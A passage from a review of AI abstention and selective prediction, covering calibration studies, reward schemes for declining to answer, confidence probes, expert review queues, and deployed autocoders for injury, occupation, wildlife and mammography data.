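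Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Every question had an option to abstain and came in two versions, one with the right answer among the other options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Each model answered both versions three times.

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points). The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the right answer was present. Two versions of ChatGPT 5.6 almost never abstained on these questions, while the three Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of them and Astra on 63%.

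Astra had the best overall score. Its results imply that when the right answer was available, it chose that answer about 34% of the time and a wrong one about 3% of the time, which gives a selective accuracy of about 92%. When the right answer was missing, it chose a wrong one about 26% of the time, so its selective accuracy was zero.

The small average increase in abstention doesn't prove that the models estimate their own knowledge poorly. A model with no information about a finding can't detect whether the right answer is on the list, so it should abstain equally often with and without the right answer there. The test counts abstaining as a mistake whenever the right answer is available, even if the model's answer would only have been a guess.

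Models can behave very differently on other tests. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 67% of questions right and a score of 43. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 24% wrong and declined only about 9%, which gives a selective accuracy of about 74%.

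### Rewarding a model for stopping

Reasoning training often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, guessing never scores lower than abstaining, so the model learns to guess. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a reward c, between 0 and 1, for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer's probability of being right is above c, which is Chow's rule again.

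The obvious way to train with this reward often failed. In a simple maze task, where the alternative to reaching the goal was to go to a safe square, one standard method ignored the safe square when c was 0.1. When c was 0.3 or more, it went there every time. Once a model almost always makes the same choice, it rarely tries the others, so training has little to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximised

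(1 − c) × ln(probability of success) + c × ln(1 − probability of error)

The first term falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so training keeps pushing the model away from always abstaining.

They trained small language models this way on mathematics problems, using instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, wrong answers fell from 79.1% of problems at the least cautious setting to 8.9% at the most cautious (c = 0.8), while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the models never abstained at the least cautious setting, these figures imply that they answered about 27% of the problems at the most cautious one and got two-thirds of those right.

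The loss of abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found may therefore come more from the reward than from reasoning itself. But this training needs answers that a computer can check, and checking is easy for a mathematics problem and much harder for legal advice.

### Training on graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues trained models to predict whether an answer was right. They collected answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets and marked each answer right or wrong. They compared two main approaches. In the first, they trained a small probe on the model's activations and left the model unchanged. In the second, they also adjusted a small set of added weights inside a copy of the model, a technique called LoRA, and asked the copy whether the answer was right.

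The tests used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, both as multiple choice and with the options removed. The models were LLaMA-2 and Mistral, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The probe beat the untrained scores on multiple choice, but LoRA was needed to beat them on free-text answers. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods and worked almost as well as 20,000. Gains became smaller after about 5,000.

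The improvement carried over to new subjects. The scores worked about as well on social science questions as on others, even though the training data contained almost no social science. They also transferred between question formats, though less easily from multiple choice to free text than from free text to multiple choice. The trained scores were lower on unanswerable questions than those from the untrained true-or-false method.

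These scores are still far from reliable. In one comparison of training settings, the better version had an average AUROC of 71.6%, so a right answer scored higher than a wrong one only about 72% of the time.

Part of what the models learned was which questions are hard. To measure this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so that only the question could help predict the grade. The resulting scores were about as good as the probe's but clearly worse than those from normal LoRA training. A score that relies on the topic could fail if the model later improves on some topics, or if new questions on a familiar topic are harder.

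This method uses the grades only to train the confidence score. Kamath and colleagues found that retraining the answering model can work better, but someone who can't retrain a company's model can still train a separate score for it. The score can also come from a different model than the one that gave the answer. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers.

Kapoor and colleagues mention active learning only as a possible use for better confidence scores. Grading only the least confident answers would miss confident mistakes, as it does with images, so grading a random sample is safer.

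### Giving up partway through

A model that reasons for thousands of tokens may go wrong long before it finishes. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate after every token the probability that the final answer will be right. The model abstains as soon as this estimate falls below a threshold.

To train the probe, they let the model finish its answers, graded them automatically, and labelled every point in the working with the final answer's grade. The probe adds about 10,000 parameters to a model with billions. The table shows results on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, when the model abstained on 90% of them.

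| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Best method that decides at a fixed point | Probe after every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

With a perfect ranking, both models would have reached 100% accuracy at this coverage. On easier school problems, the models started at 87% and 88%, and abstaining on 10% of the problems raised accuracy to 92%.

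A probe trained on the school problems worked almost as well on the competition problems as one trained on those problems directly. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse. These results are encouraging because accuracy differs so much between the two sets, but both sets consist of math problems whose answers a computer can check. The method also has a drawback, because a model that seems to be failing sometimes finds its mistake and recovers.

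### When evidence is missing

In some shifts, the questions stay the same but the model gets less of the information it needs to answer them. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first received 15 to 18 frames from each video, then six.

When two-thirds of the frames were removed, the model's average stated confidence barely fell, from 0.832 to 0.804. Ortiz concludes that the model does not recognise when it lacks evidence. But neighbouring frames are often similar, so removing two-thirds of them doesn't remove two-thirds of the useful information. The error rate without abstention rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. With a threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% and the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%, which is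 what an operator would want.

A separate test that used token probabilities gives better evidence of overconfidence, because some versions left out half of the video completely.

| Frames shown | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15–18, whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, first half only | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, second half only | 78.7% | 0.872 |

With only the first half, accuracy fell by 5 points but confidence fell by 1, so the gap between them grew from about 5 points to 9. This is a weakness, but the drop in accuracy amounts to only about 15 questions, and the model dates from before 2026.

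Another approach computes confidence from the evidence. In a different paper also called *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a language model splits a scientific claim into conditions that must all hold, and a second, smaller model checks each condition against sentences from the source. The system's confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any essential condition.

The paper reports that abstention greatly reduces error, but its results are mixed. On a set of biomedical questions, answering only the most confident 80% gave a higher error rate than answering everything, for all six language models. With GPT-4o mini, the error rate rose from 51.5% to 56.0%. On a set of scientific claims, the error rate fell, typically from about 60% to 51%. However, a version that ignored the evidence and always gave the same answer scored 100% on those claims, which suggests that every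 claim had the same correct label.

The confidence score may be part of the problem. If the evidence strongly supports one condition and doesn't mention another, the system answers that there isn't enough information, but its confidence score is high because of the first condition.

### Learning from a queue of reviews

Saketos and colleagues studied how a system can learn when to trust a language model while experts review some of its answers. The model never changes. For each question, the model produces 20 answers, and the number that agree gives one of 21 confidence levels. The system learns how accurate the model is at each level only from completed reviews.

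Experts have limited time, so each review also delays the others. In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. The queue held at most eight questions, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing one in each round. The system should defer a question when

cost of a mistake × (1 − accuracy at this level) > cost of a review + cost of the extra delay

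At these prices, the system should never defer an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. This cut-off falls as the queue grows.

The algorithm deliberately underestimates a level's accuracy until it has enough reviews. If 100,000 questions are planned, it treats a level with 9 of 10 reviewed answers correct as only about 15% accurate, and one with 90 of 100 correct as about 68% accurate. The system therefore keeps sending experts questions from levels with few reviews.

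In simulations with two small Qwen models, the advantage depended on how well agreement predicted accuracy. On two sets of mathematics problems, a system that treated agreement as the true probability of being right did about as well as the basic algorithm. On the medical exam questions, where agreement predicted accuracy poorly, that system's avoidable loss was 20 to 65 times that of a less cautious version of the algorithm.

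Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change the order of the levels. If answers with 12 votes turn out less accurate than those with 10, the system can defer the answers with 12 votes and accept those with 10.

In the simulations, experts were always right and the mix of questions never changed. The system would also need random checks of accepted answers to detect a shift at a level it had already learned to accept.

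### Can a stronger model replace the human labeller?

A stronger language model can label answers much more cheaply than people can, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Kapoor and colleagues found that a language model was a good substitute for human graders when it compared each answer with a known correct one. But new data usually comes without known correct answers, so the labeller has to work them out itself.

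Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of its accepted answers, and the stronger model used to label them makes the same mistake on 60% of those errors but no other mistakes. The measured error is then 4%. An operator with a 5% limit would accept the threshold, and no number of extra labels from the stronger model would correct the estimate. PAC labelling with the stronger model as the expert would limit disagreement between the two models, not the true error rate. Training a confidence score on these labels would also push it to rate the shared mistakes as correct.

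Wilcox and colleagues, who used language models to write and check their Arctic questions, warn that using models as judges can leave in place errors that the models share. Using a judge from a different developer may help, but developers often train on similar text, so the models' mistakes may not be independent.

People can correct the estimate by grading a random sample of the answers that the stronger model has graded. Adding the average difference between the human and model grades to the error measured using the stronger model gives an unbiased estimate. How much this reduces human work depends on how many mistakes the models share. In the example above, with very many model grades, about 190 human grades would give the same precision as 300 without the stronger model. If the models shared only one mistake in ten, about 33 would be enough.

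## What have systems in routine use shown?

In routine use, models have taken over most of the work in some large labelling jobs. When the task changed, training on new human labels helped restore coverage. There is much less evidence about how many accepted answers are right, because most of the accuracy figures come from replaying past data.

Two US statistical agencies train their models on cases that people have decided. A wildlife project did the same in a test on past images, but its results from live use cover only deferral. A German breast-screening system didn't learn from radiologists' decisions during its study, and radiologists still read every examination.

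### Coding workplace injuries

For its *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks roughly 230,000 workplaces each year to describe injuries and illnesses among their staff. A report might say that a cleaner slipped on a wet gym floor and broke an arm. The bureau assigns each report six codes, for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source of the harm and any secondary source. There are about 800 possible codes for occupation and 1,400 for source. When people did all the coding, the first pass alone took about 25,000 hours a year, according to *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (2014) by Measure, a bureau economist.

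*OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) explains that the bureau at first used a model only to review people's codes. Since the 2014 survey, the model has assigned codes when its confidence is above a threshold, and people have assigned the rest. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, by Measure, describes how to choose the threshold. Experts carefully recode 1,000 past reports. For each possible threshold, the bureau combines the model's codes above it with the original human codes below it and compares the result with the experts' codes. It then chooses the threshold that gives the best overall quality.

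This method compares the model with people instead of aiming for a fixed accuracy, which matters because people often choose the wrong code. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) compared the bureau's human process with a neural network on 1,000 reports from 2011, where neither could abstain.

| Code | Human process, correct | Neural network, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% |
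| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% |

If people coded 52.4% of events correctly no matter how hard the report was, and the model's confidence was well calibrated, the best threshold for event codes would be only about 0.52. High coverage therefore doesn't mean that nearly all the accepted codes are right.

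These accuracy figures come from replaying past data, and the network's training reports came from 2011 to 2015, so the test involved little shift. The bureau's coverage figures come from live use, but the accuracy of the accepted codes in those years is unclear.

### A pandemic and a new set of codes

The bureau's coder has been through two large shifts. The table shows the percentage of codes the model assigned, taken from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). The last column is a simple average of the six.

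| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Event | Source | Secondary source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 | 91 | 85 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 73 | 66 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 92 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 94 | 92 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 79 | 81 |

In 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had people code every report that mentioned "covid" or "corona", however confident the model was. It then added COVID-19 cases to the training data, and average coverage rose from 66% to 92% the next year. The new labels allowed the model to code these cases, but the bureau also switched to a newer type of neural network and began collecting details of injuries that led only to a job transfer or lighter duties.

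A keyword rule like this protects against confident mistakes on a new kind of case, but only if someone already knows about the shift and which words to look for. To catch unexpected changes, which one-sided feedback could hide, Measure recommends holding back a sample of cases and continually rechecking the model.

In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its labelling rules by adopting a new version of its injury codes. Under the old rules, for example, coders recorded an explosion that began as a fire only as a fire. The new version put explosions ahead of fires in the order of precedence, so the same report could now need a different code. The bureau also had to convert its old training data to the new codes.

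Coverage for the nature of the injury fell from 95% to 72%. In the same year, coverage for occupation codes, which belong to a separate classification system, rose from 83% to 89%. The new injury codes are therefore a more likely cause of the fall than a general change in the reports. Overall, the share of codes left to people rose from 8% to 19%.

Measure had warned in 2017 that new codes might require a return to manual coding until the Bureau of Labor Statistics had enough new examples. Coverage fell by 11 points, a much smaller drop than that warning suggested. After the first year of new labels, from the 2023 survey, joined the training data, coverage recovered about 3 of those points. It averaged 84% in the 2024 survey, which was still under way when the bureau published the figure. The bureau's accounts don't describe choosing reports for their training value. People assign the codes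 that the model defers, which resembles uncertainty sampling but is a by-product of normal work.

### Coding jobs and industries

In a similar task, the US Census Bureau assigns industry and occupation codes to more than 2 million write-in answers a year from its American Community Survey, which asks people to describe their work. From 2012, an older automatic coder left about 70% of cases to clerks.

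*From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the coder that the bureau introduced in late 2025 to replace the old one. It is based on Llama, an open language model from Meta. The bureau trained it on answers that clerks had coded in 2024, so it probably learned mainly from cases that the old coder had deferred. The bureau also gave it extra training on selected cases from 2023 and on "problematic" cases.

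The threshold of 0.82 gives an error rate of about 6%, which is also the highest the bureau allows for clerks. The share of cases for which the coder can assign both codes rose from 28% to 52%. Beckhusen and colleagues estimate that this leaves clerks with 500,000 fewer cases a year, but about half the cases still need a clerk. It is unclear whether the coding and error rates come from live use or from tests. The increase from 28% to 52% reflects a change of model as well as new training data, so it doesn't show how much the clerks' labels contributed.

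The new coder may still struggle with new kinds of job, and updating it can take a long time.

### Wildlife photographs

*Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs from 60 motion-activated cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. Baboons, warthogs and waterbuck made up more than 60% of the animal images, while only 22 images showed pangolins. New species can also arrive in the park, and a model can't identify a species that was missing from its training data.

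Softmax confidence can be high for an unfamiliar animal even when the model's raw outputs are low for every class. Miao and colleagues therefore used a confidence score based on "energy", which is low in such cases because it depends on the sum of exponentials that softmax divides by. They also trained the model to give low scores to images from 14 rare categories. In a test on those categories, the energy score flagged 90.1% of the images for people to check, compared with 59.3% for softmax confidence, at nearly the same coverage.

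To test retraining, the researchers randomly divided past images into two groups to represent two seasons. The model learned 26 categories from the first group and was then given the second, which had 41 categories. It accepted its own predictions for 78.7% of the second group's training images, and 92.4% of those predictions were correct. People labelled the other 21.3%, and the model then trained on their labels and its own accepted predictions.

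After retraining, the model's average accuracy across the 41 categories was 77.2%, compared with 75.8% for ordinary retraining with human labels for every image. The new method also included a technique for learning rare species, so this result doesn't show that the model's labels were as good as people's. Because the split was random, the "seasons" differed mainly in their species, not in weather or landscape.

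The model flagged only 75.7% of the images from the 15 new categories, which it hadn't been trained to treat as unknown. It classified the rest as species it had already been trained on, and these wrong labels went into the training data, though later training steps could correct them.

The live results cover 623,333 newer images from the same sites, of which the model again accepted 78.7%. Two experts checked a random sample of 1,000 accepted images and agreed with the model on 88.6%, with a standard error of about 1 point. This is the most direct live measurement of selective accuracy for any system in this section.

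At that rate, about 56,000 of the 491,000 accepted images had the wrong label. That may be tolerable for counting baboons, but not for counting rare animals. If the model mistook one in 10,000 accepted images for a pangolin, it would add about 49 false pangolins, more than twice the number of real ones in the earlier dataset.

People still had to label about 133,000 images. Miao and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 200 working days to label a million images, so labeling the deferred images would take about 27 days, compared with 125 for the full set. The real reduction in time is probably somewhat smaller, because many deferred images are dark or show only part of an animal.

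The new images included two species the model had never seen. It flagged 20 of 24 images of African wild dogs and 4 of 5 images of leopards, which is encouraging, but these are very few images. The live figures describe the model before it learned from any of the new labels, and they don't cover cameras in new places, where unfamiliar backgrounds could cause a different shift.

### Breast screening in Germany

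In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a live study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists could read examinations in a viewer with an AI system, made by the company Vara, that had two thresholds:

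- It tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal". Radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before they read the images.
- It selected the most suspicious examinations for a "safety net". The alert appeared only if a radiologist had already judged the examination unsuspicious.

Vara used past German data to set thresholds that would tag about 60% of examinations as normal and select 1.5% for the safety net. In live use, the system tagged 56.7% and selected 1.5%, so coverage stayed close to the plan. The company updated its AI models three times during the study, but never with data from the study.

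After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of a woman's two radiologists used the AI viewer, and 5.7 when neither did. With AI, they called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference could be due to chance.

The study wasn't randomised, and radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination. Some read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to another viewer for the rest, which left fewer cancers to find in the AI group. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the estimated difference depends on the adjustment. The results held up in many further checks, but they show an association and don't prove that AI caused the whole increase.

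The evidence for the safety net is more direct. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed.

The evidence for leaving normal-tagged examinations to the model is weaker. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that this would have cut readings by 56.7%, with cancer detection still 16.7% higher than in the control group. But the calculation subtracts only the cancers that radiologists found in these examinations, and the tag may have influenced how carefully they looked.

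Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged examinations when at least one of them used the AI viewer, and 0.23 when neither did. Seeing the tag might have made them miss more cancers. The difference could also come from how they chose when to use the viewer, or from chance, since the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers. Two to three years of follow-up should help show how many cancers screening missed.

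### A threshold that needed resetting

A threshold can fail even when the ranking still works, as a British trial shows. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google system ran silently at 12 London sites in 2023, without affecting patients' care. Google designed the system to replace one of two human readers, so it gives an opinion on every case it can process and doesn't defer the uncertain ones.

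The researchers had used data from 2016 to set the system's threshold for calling women back. After about two weeks, the system would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers then raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The system's AUROC for separating breasts with and without cancer was 0.98 on both the old and new data, although the new data included only 73 women with cancer. Resetting the threshold therefore suited the problem better than retraining. The researchers noticed the problem quickly because the rate at which a system calls women back, like coverage, can be measured before anyone knows who has cancer.
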